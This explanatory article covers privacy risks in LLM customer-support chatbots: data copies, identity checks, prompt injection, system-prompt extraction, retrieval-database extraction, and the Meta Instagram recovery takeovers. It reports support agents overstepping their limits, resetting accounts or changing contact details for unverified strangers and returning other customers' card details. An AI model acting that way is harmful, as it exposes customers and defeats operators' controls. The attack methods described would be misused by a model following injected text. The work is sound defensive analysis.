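# Privacy vulnerabilities in customer-support chatbots built on large language models

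## How a support chatbot works and where customer data goes

A customer-support chatbot is a text or voice system that uses a large language model to answer a company's customers. A large language model is a program trained on a great deal of text to continue whatever text it receives. A chatbot that can also act, for instance by cancelling an order or replacing a bank card, is called a support agent. Neither is much use without personal data, which is any information about an identifiable person, such as a name, an address, an order history or a voice recording. A privacy vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone see or use this data without the right to do so.

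Older support bots followed a script. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) describes how one company replaced such a bot. The old bot used a tree of rules, and each request followed a branch that fetched a record or gave a prewritten answer. The replacement gives a model the company's rules and a list of tools. The model picks a tool, gets the result, and then either picks another or answers. The engineers found this design simpler to extend. However, much of the privacy risk arises because no programmer decides in advance which records will appear in which conversation.

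### The parts of the system

The customer sees a chat window or hears a voice on a phone line. Behind the scenes, an application assembles the context, which is all the text the model receives when it writes a reply. The context normally starts with the system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions on matters such as tone and refunds, followed by the conversation so far. The application can add to this by retrieval, which means searching documents or records and pasting in what it finds. The model can also call tools, which are functions for tasks such as looking up an order or sending an email. Much of the customer data is in the customer relationship management (CRM) system, where a company keeps records of its customers and its dealings with them.

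*Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes a working example at the bank Nubank. The agent answers the question "Where is my card?" using three tools. One fetches the logged-in customer's identity, address and account details, another checks the delivery, and the third orders a replacement card to the same address or a new one. The earliest version could only search help articles and pass the customer to a person. After Nubank added the tools and a step-by-step routine and made other changes, the share of customers whose problem was solved without a human rose by 29 percentage points. Companies are therefore paying in large part for the same access that creates the risk.

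When the agent fails, a human takes over and receives the data. *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (2026) describes a deployment in which the human sees the customer's question, the necessary part of the conversation, the agent's attempted reply and the material it retrieved. That system also logs every turn. Nubank logs every tool call, with inputs and outputs, and masks the sensitive fields.

Outside vendors supply many of these parts. *AI Privacy Risks & Mitigations Large Language Models (LLMs)*, published by the board of the European Union's data-protection authorities (EDPB, 2025), includes a plan for a support chatbot at an imaginary seller of kitchen equipment. Even in this simple plan, the model runs in someone else's cloud, and the chatbot connects to analytics tools, payment services, and email and marketing software. Isabel Barberá wrote the report as an outside contractor, and it does not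 necessarily give the board's position.

### One question about a parcel

In an invented example, Ana Duarte has ordered a kettle from an online shop, and it has not arrived. She logs in, opens the chat window and types that order 40718 is late. The shop rents its chatbot from a software vendor, which pays a model provider to run the model.

The chat window sends Ana's message to the vendor's application, which saves it in a transcript. The application then builds the context from the shop's system prompt, Ana's name and her message, and sends it to the model provider. The model cannot open the shop's database, so it can only output a short text request to use the order-lookup tool for number 40718. The application runs that lookup in the shop's CRM and gets back Ana's name, her address at 9 Harbour Street and the carrier's latest report on the parcel. It also searches the shop's help pages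 for the policy on late deliveries, which adds text but no personal data. The application adds all of this to the context and sends it to the model provider again. The provider sends back the model's reply that the kettle is at the depot and should reach 9 Harbour Street on Thursday.

Ana moved last week. The chatbot has no tool for redirecting a parcel, so the application opens a ticket in the CRM, attaches the conversation and order details, and passes her to a human.

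What the model provider keeps depends on its terms and the settings the vendor chose. According to its developer documentation, OpenAI keeps abuse-detection logs, which may contain prompts and replies, for up to 30 days by default, and longer where the law or the prevention of harm requires it. One of its main interfaces also stores responses for at least 30 days by default, and another keeps whole conversations until the business deletes them. Businesses can apply for Zero Data Retention, but OpenAI must approve it and it does not cover every feature. If Ana's vendor uses the interface that stores responses and left the default settings in place, the copies listed below would exist, each containing her name, address and order number.

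| Copy | Holder | Made by the chat? | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order record in the CRM | Shop | No | Until the shop deletes it |
| Delivery record | Carrier | No | Until the carrier deletes it |
| Chat transcript | Chatbot vendor | Yes | As the contract provides |
| Log of tool calls | Chatbot vendor | Yes | As the contract provides |
| Abuse-monitoring log | Model provider | Yes | Up to 30 days, with exceptions |
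| Stored responses | Model provider | Yes | At least 30 days |
| Support ticket | Shop | Yes | Until the shop deletes it |

Ana's question increased the number of copies of her data from two to seven. Four organisations now hold those copies, including two she has probably never heard of. A phone call could add a recording. The total would be different at a shop with other settings, but it would rarely stay at two.

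Most of this was avoidable, because the chatbot didn't need Ana's address to tell her that her parcel would come on Thursday. Gupta and colleagues make it a rule that a tool returns only the fields the model needs, mostly for reasons of cost and accuracy. The rule would also have helped Ana. If the lookup had returned only a status and a date, her address would have been missing from all five new copies until she typed in the new one.

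### Four routes of exposure

Ana's data can leak through the chatbot's reply, a tool, a stored copy or a model trained on the data. A defence against one of these leaks may not stop the others.

The simplest leak is through the chatbot's reply. If the lookup tool accepts any order number and nothing checks that the order belongs to the logged-in customer, a stranger who types 40718 learns Ana's address. This takes no skill, because the chatbot is working as its builders designed it.

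A chatbot's tools can cause harm even when its replies look harmless. Someone who impersonated a bank customer and reached a tool like Nubank's could have a new card sent to an address they chose, and the chat would show only a polite confirmation. Attackers took over Instagram accounts this way. Tools can also send data outside the company, for example when an email containing a customer's address goes to the wrong person.

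Stored copies of customer data can be exposed even if nobody ever talks to the chatbot. In October 2026 Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (2026) reported on 302.ai, a company that passes requests from businesses and individuals to the big model providers. Researchers at the security outlet Cybernews had found 17.6 million of its files in cloud storage that anyone could open, including logs from a sex-doll manufacturer's support chatbot. They found no sign that criminals had taken the data. Malwarebytes' *AI chatbot provider exposes 346,000 customer files* (2024) reports a similar exposure at WotNot, a start-up that lets companies build their own chatbots, and notes that such a firm adds another party between the customer and the company. In Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), third parties were involved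 in 48% of all breaches. That figure covers every kind of system and gives no rate for chatbots, but it is a reason to include vendors when tracing where customer data goes.

Training is the slowest route. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a company's own examples, and old support conversations are an obvious source. A model can memorise parts of its training data and reproduce them later, so Ana's address might in principle appear in an answer to somebody else. Deleting her transcript would not remove it from the model. Contracts rule out some of this training. OpenAI has not trained on data from its developer interface since March 2023 unless a business opts in, and Nubank's agreements forbid its model providers to train on its data. Such terms bind the provider, but Ana's shop and its chatbot vendor hold their own transcripts, and either could use them for fine-tuning.

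In *Agents That Know Too Much*, Lahjouji and Colaco (2026) argue that filtering a chatbot's replies, many companies' first idea, is not enough to protect privacy. When a model only answered questions, a company could enforce privacy at a single point, the final answer. But an agent handles sensitive data well before it answers, in the queries it writes, the rows it gets back, the details it passes to tools and the notes it keeps in memory. Someone who can read the logs sees all of that, even if the reply contains nothing sensitive.

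### Prompt injection

Apart from access checks, the safety of the chatbot's replies and tools depends on the model following the company's instructions. Outsiders can undermine this with a well-known attack called prompt injection, which is text that makes a model follow an outsider's instructions.

In direct prompt injection, the person in the chat types something meant to override the system prompt. According to *Data Security in Large Language Models* (2025), the usual aims are to turn the model to a different task and to make it reveal its hidden instructions. Indirect prompt injection arrives in material that the model reads, such as a form, a ticket or an email. David C's 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, gives the example of a job applicant who never touches the recruiter's system but hides a line in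 a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve it. The delivery note on an order at Ana's shop could be used in the same way, since a field meant for the driver may well end up in the model's context.

Indirect prompt injection is usually the greater privacy risk. A customer who attacks the chatbot directly uses their own login, and if the shop's software ties each lookup to that login, they can reach little beyond their own orders. Text that an attacker plants takes effect in someone else's conversation, with that person's data in the context, or on the screen of an employee who can open every account.

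A language model can't reliably ignore instructions from the wrong source because it has no dependable way to identify their source. It takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token from all the ones before it. The system prompt, Ana's complaint and the delivery note reach it as one sequence of tokens. David C compares this with SQL injection, an old flaw in which a database ran text from a web form as a command. Programmers fixed that flaw by sending the command and the form text to the database separately, so that it can never run the form text as a command. They can't do the same with a language model because it receives instructions and all other text through a single input.

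Developers can put labels or markers around the untrusted text, which helps, but *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) points out that these do not create a hard security boundary. The model usually follows the labels because of its training, but nothing forces it to. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that perfect prevention is impossible in any model that represents instructions and data in the same mathematical space, unless something in the architecture enforces a separation. The proof does not establish how often attacks succeed against a particular chatbot, and good training may make successful attacks rare.

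David C advises planning for the rare case. A designer should ask what an attacker could do with direct use of every tool the model can call, and should set the limits in ordinary software, which does not depend on the model's judgement. At Ana's shop, the attacker could look up orders, and could also redirect parcels if the shop added a tool for that.

### Three kinds of evidence

Press reports call almost any such event a breach or a leak. The Tech Times UK article on 302.ai uses the phrase "stunning breach" under its headline, then correctly explains that nobody has confirmed a theft. Confirmed theft, data left exposed with no known misuse, and a researcher's demonstration are three different things.

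Confirmed theft means that someone without the right to the data is known to have taken it. The telecoms company Verizon uses a similar test in its yearly survey of security incidents. Its definition of a breach, as reprinted by ASIS International, requires confirmed disclosure to an unauthorised party, not just potential exposure. This is slightly broader than theft, since it would also cover a file sent to the wrong person by mistake. A confirmed theft shows that the flaw was real, that an attacker found it and that people's data was lost, but it often reveals much less about how the theft happened. Verizon's *Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) says that details are often missing even from its own data, which it attributes to a "culture of secrecy" and the difficulty of responding to incidents. A company may admit to a theft and never explain whether the model, a tool or a stolen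 password was at fault.

In the 302.ai and Sears Home Services cases, data was left open. In *Lessons From A Chatbot Incident*, Fowler describes finding about 3.7 million chatbot records from Sears Home Services, a repair company, in databases without a password. Such cases are good evidence of what companies collect, because the finder has seen the files, but poor evidence of whether anyone was harmed. An outsider who finds an open database usually cannot see the owner's access records, so "no evidence of misuse" may only mean that nobody has been able to check. The file totals also don't show how many people were affected. Of the 17.6 million files at 302.ai, about 144,000 were chat logs, and an unknown share of those were the manufacturer's support chats.

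A researcher's demonstration shows that an attack can work, but not that a criminal has used it or how many other systems have the same flaw. A test on a live system is stronger evidence than one on a laboratory copy because the live system has the defences its owner actually put in place. Wharton's *Two Early 2026 AI Exposures* (2026) describes a live case in which an automated attacker built by the security firm CodeWall took under two hours to get into the database behind Lilli, an AI system for the staff of the consultancy McKinsey, and gain access to 46.5 million chat messages. McKinsey reported no evidence that anyone beyond the researchers had reached client data. Lilli is an internal tool, not a support chatbot. The attacker did not have to fool the model, because it got in through SQL injection, an old database flaw, using connections that required no login.

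## Checking who is asking

Ana logged in before she asked about her kettle, so the shop's software knew whose order to fetch. Many people who contact support can't log in because they have forgotten a password or lost a phone, and that is often why they are writing. The company must still authenticate them, which means checking that they are who they say they are. Authorization is the separate step of deciding which data and actions an authenticated person may use. Even correct authorization rules can't protect a customer's data if the company has mistaken someone else for that customer.

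### Why the check belongs outside the model

A chatbot that checks identity itself can rely only on the conversation. The operator can instruct it to verify every customer first, but the model generates the result of that check as text, and a stranger with a convincing story can influence what it writes. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at Lumen's Black Lotus Labs, told the news site Krebs on Security (2026) that chatbots are as open to persuasion and trickery as human support staff. Chatbots may be more vulnerable to repeated attempts, because an employee may remember a suspicious caller, whereas a chatbot typically starts every conversation afresh. A stranger can therefore keep trying unless other software counts the attempts.

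Ordinary code compares two values and stops if they differ, no matter how convincing the user's story is. When Ana logged in, the shop's software stored her customer number in a session, its record of who is using that browser. If the model requests an order lookup, the application should take the customer number from the session and ignore any number the model supplies.

The same principle applies to a password reset. The safest reset tool lets the model specify only an account, not an email address. The code then looks up the address on file and sends the reset link there. If a stranger talked the model into requesting a reset for Ana, Ana would get an email she hadn't asked for, and the stranger would not receive the link.

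Code is also easier to test than a model. A programmer can write a test that tries to send Ana's link to somebody else's address, and run it after every change. If the comparison is missing, the test fails. Testers who try a thousand stories on a model learn how often those stories worked, which is useful, but they still don't know whether the next one will.

During the check, the model can still explain which proof the shop needs or suggest looking in the spam folder for a missing code, but it shouldn't decide whether the proof is good enough.

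### An email address is not proof

Moving the check into code doesn't help if the code accepts information that anyone could know. ServiceNow, which sells software for running company help desks, had this flaw in its AI platform. Knowles (2026), in *'BodySnatcher' flaw lets hackers hijack ServiceNow AI agents*, reported that an attacker with no login needed only an employee's email address to impersonate that employee to the software's virtual agent. The attacker could then trigger AI agents under the identity of any such employee, including an administrator. An email address is useful for finding a record, but it can't show who is typing, because colleagues and anyone with the employee's business card also know it.

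ServiceNow rated the flaw critical, with a severity of 9.3 out of 10, in *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), its entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Aaron Costello of the security firm AppOmni found the flaw. According to The Hacker News, he reported it in October 2025, and ServiceNow patched most of the systems it hosts on October 30. Customers who run the software themselves also received the patch but had to install it, so some may have stayed exposed for longer.

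The Hacker News reported no evidence that attackers had used the flaw, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA listed its exploitation as "none" in January 2026, so this was a researcher's demonstration. It mainly concerned internal help desks, which serve a company's own staff, rather than customer chatbots. It still matters to anyone buying a support chatbot, because someone who passes as an employee may reach every customer's records, whereas passing as Ana should give access only to hers. ServiceNow classed the weakness as running with unnecessary privileges, meaning that the software had more access than it needed.

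### Four checks and the people they shut out

Weak identity checks also occur in customer-facing systems. *Hacking AI customer service agents* (Ayoub and De Ceukelaire, 2026) describes research for the security conference DEF CON 34 that earned over $50,000 in rewards from companies. Many of the findings depended on weak identity checks.

A company has four common ways to check a customer. Each one also turns away some honest people.

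| Check | What passing it shows | Who fails it despite being honest |
|---|---|---|
| Existing login | The person has the password, or a device that is still logged in | Everyone who is locked out |
| Code sent to contact details on file | The person can read that mailbox or use that phone now | People who have lost the phone or mailbox |
| Knowledge questions | The person knows some facts about the customer | People who have forgotten their answers |
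| Caller ID | The call displays the customer's number | People calling from another phone |

An existing login is the best choice when the customer has one, because the chatbot then adds no new check for an attacker to get around. The company can still answer general questions from anyone and require a login only for questions about an account. NIST, the US standards agency, requires customers to log in before they add another way of logging in. Its *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements* treats changing the phone number that receives login codes as adding a new way of logging in. NIST wrote these rules for US government services, but they are a sensible standard for a shop or a bank too. A support agent that changes such a number because someone in a chat asked falls well short of them.

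A code helps customers who can't log in but can still use a phone or mailbox the company has on file. NIST asks for a random code of at least six digits and a limit on wrong guesses. Where the code goes matters most, because only a code sent to a phone or address already on file shows any connection with the account. Companies also send codes to new addresses to confirm that a customer can receive mail there. NIST specifies the same kind of code for this purpose, but a stranger can pass this check with their own mailbox.

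Even a code that goes to the right place shows only that someone controls a mailbox or phone number, and criminals sometimes take those over. NIST therefore restricts codes sent by text message or phone call, and advises services to look for warning signs such as a new SIM card or a number that has just moved to another carrier. It also expects services to let family members register a shared phone, in which case a code identifies the household at best. Some customers have no mobile coverage, so NIST requires an alternative for them. Customers must also be able to register at least two recovery addresses, so a lost phone need not lock them out of their account.

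Knowledge questions ask for facts such as a postcode, a past order or the name of a first pet. IDPro, an association for digital identity professionals, defines the method as using information that both sides know but that is not necessarily secret. This is a particular weakness for support chatbots because they collect the same personal data that the questions ask for. A stranger who obtained Ana's transcript could probably pass her shop's questions. Each time the chatbot asks them, the answers also end up in another transcript.

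Knowledge questions need no device, so they help customers who have lost access to both their phone and their email. But someone with a leaked file may answer more accurately than a customer who chose the answers ten years ago. NIST forbids services from prompting for security questions when customers choose a password, and does not include them among its standard recovery methods. A company that still uses them should compare the answers in code, so that the correct ones never enter the model's context, where the model might reveal them.

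Caller ID is the weakest of the four because, as Ayoub and De Ceukelaire note, callers can fake it. It is useful for finding a customer's record before the real check. A company that relies on it alone to verify callers may read out a customer's address to a stranger, and a customer whose phone has been stolen can't pass the check from a friend's phone.

Some people will fail every check on the list. NIST allows them to recover the account with codes they printed in advance, through a trusted friend who receives a code, or by repeating the identity check from when the account was opened. It accepts that recovery may take much longer than a login. The company can use the wait to notify the owner, who can then object before a stranger gets in. A company can also decide not to restore access without proof. IDPro gives the example of Reddit, where a user who has lost the password, the registered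 devices and the backup codes loses the account permanently.

How much of this a company needs depends on what the account is worth to its owner and to a thief. Ana's shop could tell her to open a new account and leave the old orders closed, and she would lose very little. Losing a bank account or fifteen years of photographs is much more serious, and the pressure to make recovery easy is strongest for accounts like these.

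### The Instagram account takeovers

In *Making it Easier to Access Account Support on Facebook and Instagram* (2025), Meta admitted that its support had not always met expectations. It promised simpler verification, better recognition of familiar devices and locations, and an optional selfie video as further proof of identity. It also reported that the success rate for users recovering hacked accounts in the US and Canada had risen by over 30% in relative terms that year.

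In March 2026 Meta rolled out an AI support assistant that could reset passwords on Facebook, with Instagram to follow. It also began offering the assistant to people who could not log in to either service, starting with select cases in the US and Canada. Meta advertised on its product page that the assistant could change contact information and help people regain access, "now on Facebook and coming soon to Instagram."

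Krebs on Security reported that over the last weekend of May, intruders posted pro-Iranian images from the Instagram accounts of the Obama White House and the Chief Master Sergeant of the US Space Force. Hackers also claimed to have seized short usernames with a resale value of more than half a million dollars, and said they had gained access through Meta's support chatbot. The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* reports that Meta later confirmed a flaw in an AI-assisted recovery system it calls High Touch Support, but disputed that the Obama White House account was compromised this way.

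Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a June 5 letter to Nebraska's attorney general, explains the failure. Someone locked out of Instagram could ask the tool to email a password reset link. The system should have rejected the request if the person gave an address that differed from the one on the account. Instead, it sent the link to the address they gave. Whoever received it could set a new password, and could log in unless the owner had turned on two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity.

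The intruders could have accessed email addresses, phone numbers, dates of birth, posts, direct messages, activity history and linked accounts. The theft of the accounts is confirmed, but Meta wrote that it did not know what personal information, if any, the intruders had accessed. The direct messages also included messages from other people, who may never learn that a stranger could read what they wrote.

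#### How many accounts

Meta reported in the Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) that 20,225 people were affected, including 30 in Maine. The entry does not specify whether the total is worldwide.

Meta told Nebraska that its count of 37 users there was an upper bound, and SecurityWeek said the same of the total, 20,225. Meta had counted accounts without two-factor authentication whose passwords someone had reset through the tool and which an outsider had probably entered. Some of the people who reset the passwords may have been the real owners, using the tool as Meta intended. Press reports often left out this caveat. Infosecurity Magazine described all 20,225 accounts as compromised, and this week in security's *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* put "at least" before the figure, presenting an upper bound as a minimum.

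Two-factor authentication prevented unwanted resets from leading to lost accounts. Engadget clarified in a correction to *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* (2026) that hackers had targeted accounts with this protection but had not taken them over. Even codes by text message, the weakest version on offer, would probably have been enough, according to Krebs on Security. The protection worked because Instagram still required the second proof at login after the faulty reset. If the recovery tool had also been able to switch off two-factor authentication, the hackers might have taken over these accounts too. But the protection is optional, and customers can lose access to their second proof, so a company can't use it as an excuse for a weak recovery check.

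#### When the abuse began and ended

Meta told Maine that the breach occurred on April 17 and was discovered on May 31. This week in security says the hacks began around April 17. Engadget, citing 404 Media, reported that Telegram users had been discussing the flaw since March, but Krebs on Security described word spreading on several Telegram channels only on May 31. All three dates could be right if a small group knew about the flaw early and published instructions much later. The March discussions do not prove that anyone lost an account that month, but April 17 may be only the earliest misuse that Meta found.

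It is less clear when the exploitation ended. Meta wrote that it disabled the tool on the day it identified the exploitation, and its spokesman Andy Stone announced on June 1 that the issue was resolved. But on June 2 more users reported losing their accounts, and members of the same Telegram channels claimed the method still worked, according to TechCrunch reporting relayed by The Next Web.

Those later reports could have appeared even if the abuse had stopped. An owner might not notice a Saturday takeover until Tuesday. Meta was also locking affected accounts until their owners authenticated again, which could look like another hack, and people selling stolen usernames had a reason to boast. But a second route could still have been open, so May 31 is best read as the date Meta believes the abuse stopped.

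Even by Meta's dates, the abuse went on for about six weeks before the company discovered it. NIST requires services to notify the owner after any account recovery, using contact details already on file, and to explain how to dispute the recovery. Such notices can reveal a flaw like this much sooner, because owners know which resets they did not request. Meta did not say in its letter whether Instagram had sent any at the time.

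#### A bug or a badly designed chatbot?

In 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*, hackers said they had asked the chatbot to change the email address on an account and that it had done so. Meta said "the tool itself worked properly and functioned as intended" and blamed a bug in "a separate code path."

These descriptions can largely be reconciled, because the hackers described what they saw in the chat window, while Meta described which piece of software lacked the comparison. The one real difference is that Meta said the system sent a reset link to the wrong address, while press reports said the chatbot also attached the new address to the victim's account.

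If Meta's account is right, the fix belongs in ordinary code, not in a more cautious model. The function that sends the link should make the comparison, so that it covers every route to a password reset, including any that programmers add later. If press reports are right, Meta also needs to stop the chatbot from changing contact details for people who haven't proved who they are. It would also have to restore the old details on every affected account, since future reset links and security warnings would otherwise go to the thief.

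The programmer Simon Willison (2026) thought the case hardly qualified as prompt injection. He thought the mistake was connecting a support bot to the whole recovery process, so that a single request could lead to an account takeover. That is the more useful diagnosis for anyone building such a system. Meta's statement may be accurate about the tool, but Meta chose a design in which the tool accepts an email address from a stranger and is safe only if a check elsewhere works.

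Human agents are less reliable than The Next Web suggested when it argued that one would have verified the caller before making the change. The same article mentions criminals who bribed telecom insiders to get control of victims' phone numbers, and Goldin's comparison of chatbots with support staff was a warning about both. A company that replaced the chatbot with people without adding the missing comparison to the code would still depend on every employee to verify callers correctly.

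#### Meta's remedies

Besides disabling the tool, Meta cancelled every reset link that had come through the faulty route. This stopped anyone from using an old link but did not lock out intruders who had already set a new password. Meta therefore required users of all potentially affected accounts to authenticate at a security checkpoint before they could get in, and told them to reset their passwords through verified channels.

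Before relaunching the tool, Meta promised to make the system check the email address against the account "before any password reset is initiated." It also began reviewing similar recovery processes on its other platforms, which is the right response to a missing check because programmers often reuse the same design. It said it would notify users and recommend two-factor authentication. According to the Maine Attorney General's listing, the notices are dated June 19, almost three weeks after the discovery, and Meta offered no identity-theft protection.

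Switching off the tool also took it away from honest users who were locked out. Some of the people who had lost accounts told 404 Media they had no way to reach a human about it.

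## Limiting what prompts, searches and account tools can reveal

When Ana has logged in, the shop knows who she is, but it still has to decide what the chatbot may read on her behalf. One rule settles most of these decisions. Whatever enters the context may come out in a reply, so the company must set the limit before the model receives the data. Rich Harang of the chipmaker Nvidia gave a blunter version at a security conference in August 2025, according to SC Media's *Black Hat* (2025): "if the LLM can see it, the attacker can use it." (LLM is short for large language model.)

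A builder can apply the rule by imagining that the customer can read the model's whole context. If the context contains only the shop's instructions, its public help pages and the customer's own records, even the worst possible reply would reveal very little. If it also contains another customer's ticket, that person's privacy depends on the model not quoting the ticket.

Giving the model broad access and instructing it to be discreet is easier than following the rule, but it isn't reliable. Researchers have bypassed such instructions in tests of system prompts, retrieval databases and account tools, so the rule is not overcautious.

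### System prompts

The system prompt is part of every conversation, so every visitor can try to extract it. The model can repeat, summarise or translate any part of it. Developers train many models to withhold it, which makes a leak less likely but doesn't rule it out.

In *When AI Meets the Web*, Kaya, Landerer and colleagues (2025) tried to extract system prompts from chatbots on 300 randomly chosen live websites. All the sites used the same popular plugin, which lets owners add a ready-made chatbot without programming. A plain request for the system prompt worked in 1% of cases. The researchers then exploited a flaw in the plugin that let them add forged messages to the conversation, and obtained system prompts from 219 of the 300 chatbots (73%). They had no original prompts for comparison, so they counted any reply with at least three sentences that read like instructions to a chatbot.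 The plugin's developer has since released critical fixes, and extracting prompts from a chatbot without the flaw should be harder.

How much damage a leaked system prompt does depends on what the company wrote in it. About 76% of the leaked prompts were harmless variations on standard templates, and 97% told the chatbot to turn down questions outside its job.

Other researchers have reached the same result without that plugin. Akdag's *From Recon to Full System Prompt Exfiltration* describes an authorised test of a live support chatbot in which the tester, using only a browser and no login, obtained the complete system prompt and the descriptions of its internal tools. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (2026) analyses 407 leaked or reconstructed system prompts from 62 vendors, all taken from volunteer-maintained collections. *Just Ask* (2026) tested ways of extracting system prompts from leading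 models and concludes that "prompt secrecy is not achievable with current technology." That is a strong conclusion, but a company loses nothing by planning for its system prompt to be exposed.

A company can prepare for its system prompt leaking by writing one that it could publish. OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, guidance from a software security non-profit, advises companies to keep passwords, access keys and database details out of the prompt. Personal data shouldn't be there either. It can end up there when someone pastes in a real support conversation as an example of good service, which puts that customer's details into every visitor's chat.

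OWASP also warns against using the system prompt as a security control. One of its examples is a bank whose prompt states that customers may transfer at most $5,000 a day. A leak would reveal the limit, but the serious problem would be enforcing the limit only through the prompt. If the payment software enforces it, disclosing the number would do little harm. Hiding the prompt would not help much anyway, because attackers can work out many of a chatbot's rules from its answers.

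In laboratory tests by Kaya and colleagues, firmly worded system prompts often stopped attempts to use a chatbot for unrelated work, such as writing code. They gave little protection against attempts to misuse its tools, which matters more for privacy. If a prompt containing an access key leaks, the company has to cancel the key, because rewording the prompt leaves the attacker with a key that still works.

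### Retrieved tickets and documents

Retrieval is a bigger privacy risk than the system prompt because it can bring customer records into the model's context. Support teams often want the chatbot to search old tickets for solutions missing from the help pages, but those tickets also contain names, addresses and complaints.

In a common design, the software converts each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for passages with similar meanings. It converts the customer's question the same way and returns the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. This selects passages by relevance, without checking who is allowed to read them.

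Suppose the shop adds Ana's ticket to the records its chatbot searches. A week later another customer, Tom Reed, asks why his kettle is late. Ana's ticket may well be the closest match, so the application pastes it into the model's context for Tom's chat, including her old and new addresses. The model might use only the general advice in the ticket, or it might leak Ana's address without any attack by telling Tom that his kettle is on its way to 9 Harbour Street.

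#### Searches with and without access checks

In *Securing the Agent*, Arceo and Narsing (2026) of the software company Red Hat tested how often this kind of mix-up happens with and without access checks in OGX, an open-source system for building agents. They put 300 artificial documents for three departments in a shared store and had users from one department search for another's documents. Without access checks, between 98% and 100% of these searches returned at least one forbidden passage. With the checks on, none of 300 searches did.

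The checks also prevented all 90 of the researchers' prompt-injection attempts from retrieving another department's data, because the search never returned the forbidden passages to the model. Without the checks, 62% to 80% of the attempts succeeded, depending on the set-up. The checks added about 19 milliseconds to a reply that took several seconds, so speed is not a good reason to leave them out.

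The near-total leakage comes from users who were looking for other people's documents, so it doesn't measure how often someone like Tom would come across Ana's ticket by accident. The perfect result with checks depends on every document being labeled with the right owner. If an employee files Ana's ticket under Tom's account, Tom will be able to see it despite the check.

The filter should also run as part of the search. Some systems search everything first and then discard what the customer may not see. This is safe, but other people's passages can fill the list of best matches, leaving almost nothing after filtering. In one of Arceo and Narsing's tests, such a search found all the right passages in a store of 100 but only 0.2% of them in a store of 50,000. A company may then be tempted to switch the filter off because the chatbot has become useless.

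Filters in application code can also fail because programmers make mistakes. *Beyond Similarity Search* (2026) simulated such mistakes and found leaks in two of 1,000 queries (0.2%), but none when the database itself filtered the rows. The 0.2% depends on which bugs the study simulated, so it can't predict any real company's rate. But at that rate, a chatbot that handled 100,000 queries a month would leak data 200 times a month, and few affected customers would know to complain.

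#### Copying a database through the chat

An attacker may want the whole collection of tickets. In *External Data Extraction Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, He, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured how much of such a collection an ordinary user could copy by chatting. They built two databases of 1,000 records each, one from online medical consultations and the other from emails from the energy company Enron. They connected these to four models from 2024 and 2025 and, in half of the tests, instructed the models not to disclose the stored text.

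The instruction worked well against older attacks but did little against a new one that the researchers designed. On the medical records, most of the older attacks recovered nothing from the three commercial models, and the best recovered 16%. The new attack recovered between 34% and 49% of the records, depending on the model, within about 300 queries.

*Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)* (Qi, Sahu and colleagues, 2026) compared six attacks and four defences on four datasets. Without a defence, the most productive attack scored 61% on average at the retrieval stage. When the search ignored passages only loosely related to the question, the score fell to 24%.

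These scores measure the share of retrieved passages that were not repeats, not the share of the database retrieved. An attacker who retrieves ten passages, six of them different, scores 60% whether the database holds twenty records or a million. One attack's score rose from 25% to 31% under the same defence, probably because the defence removed repeats from the count. That attack used ordinary-looking questions, and a filter meant to reject suspicious questions didn't stop it either. A stricter relevance threshold reduced nearly every attack's score to almost zero, but it also removed passages that honest users needed.

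Upgrading to a better model may not stop the leaks. In *LeakDojo*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026) ran six attacks against fourteen models and found that those better at following instructions tended to leak more. This makes sense, since an attacker's request is also an instruction. But the finding is only a correlation, and developers can train a capable model to refuse such requests.

These extraction tests all assume that the chatbot searches the entire database for any user's question. A company can instead limit each customer's searches to public help pages and that customer's own tickets. An attacker logged in to his own account could then retrieve only those pages and his own tickets, whatever extraction method he used.

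The shop can still use what its staff learned from old cases. An employee can rewrite a good solution as a help article that leaves out the customer's details. Software that removes names from tickets is quicker but will miss some.

The search index needs the same protection as the tickets. Lahjouji and Colaco point out that attackers can sometimes reconstruct text from embeddings, and that search scores can reveal whether a particular document is in the collection. *SoK* (2026), a review of privacy research on retrieval, found relatively few proposals for protecting the embeddings themselves. For now, companies should treat a file of embeddings as a copy of the customer data it came from, even though it looks like meaningless numbers.

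### Account tools

Account tools make a vulnerability more harmful because they can access and change current records. The most important design choice is whether a lookup accepts any identifier or works only for the logged-in customer.

The safe version takes the customer number from the session, so a stranger who types order number 40718 gets nothing. The tool should give the same answer for an order that doesn't exist, so that strangers can't find out which order numbers are real.

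Tenable's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* (2025) demonstrates the unsafe version. Tenable, a security firm, built a holiday-booking agent in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents without programming. It loaded the agent's files with invented customers and credit card details, so the demonstration exposed nobody's data. The agent also had restrictive instructions.

Tenable had chosen a function that fetched one reservation at a time, expecting this to keep customers to their own bookings. But nothing checked whether a reservation belonged to the person asking for it. When the testers asked for three reservations by number, without using prompt injection, the agent called the function once for each and returned the card details for all three.

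The same agent could edit the price of a reservation as well as its dates. The testers used a prompt injection to cut the price of a trip from $1,000 to $0. Tenable advises companies to restrict updates to the fields that customers need to change, and to split up data stores where necessary. Card numbers, for example, could be stored separately, because an agent that changes travel dates doesn't need to read them.

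#### Why checking the identifier may not be enough

If a support agent can open every account, any customer may persuade it to open somebody else's. Security researchers call this general weakness the confused deputy problem. *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026), a set of tests for business agents, describes a confused deputy as a program that holds authority for many parties and uses it for someone who lacks that authority.

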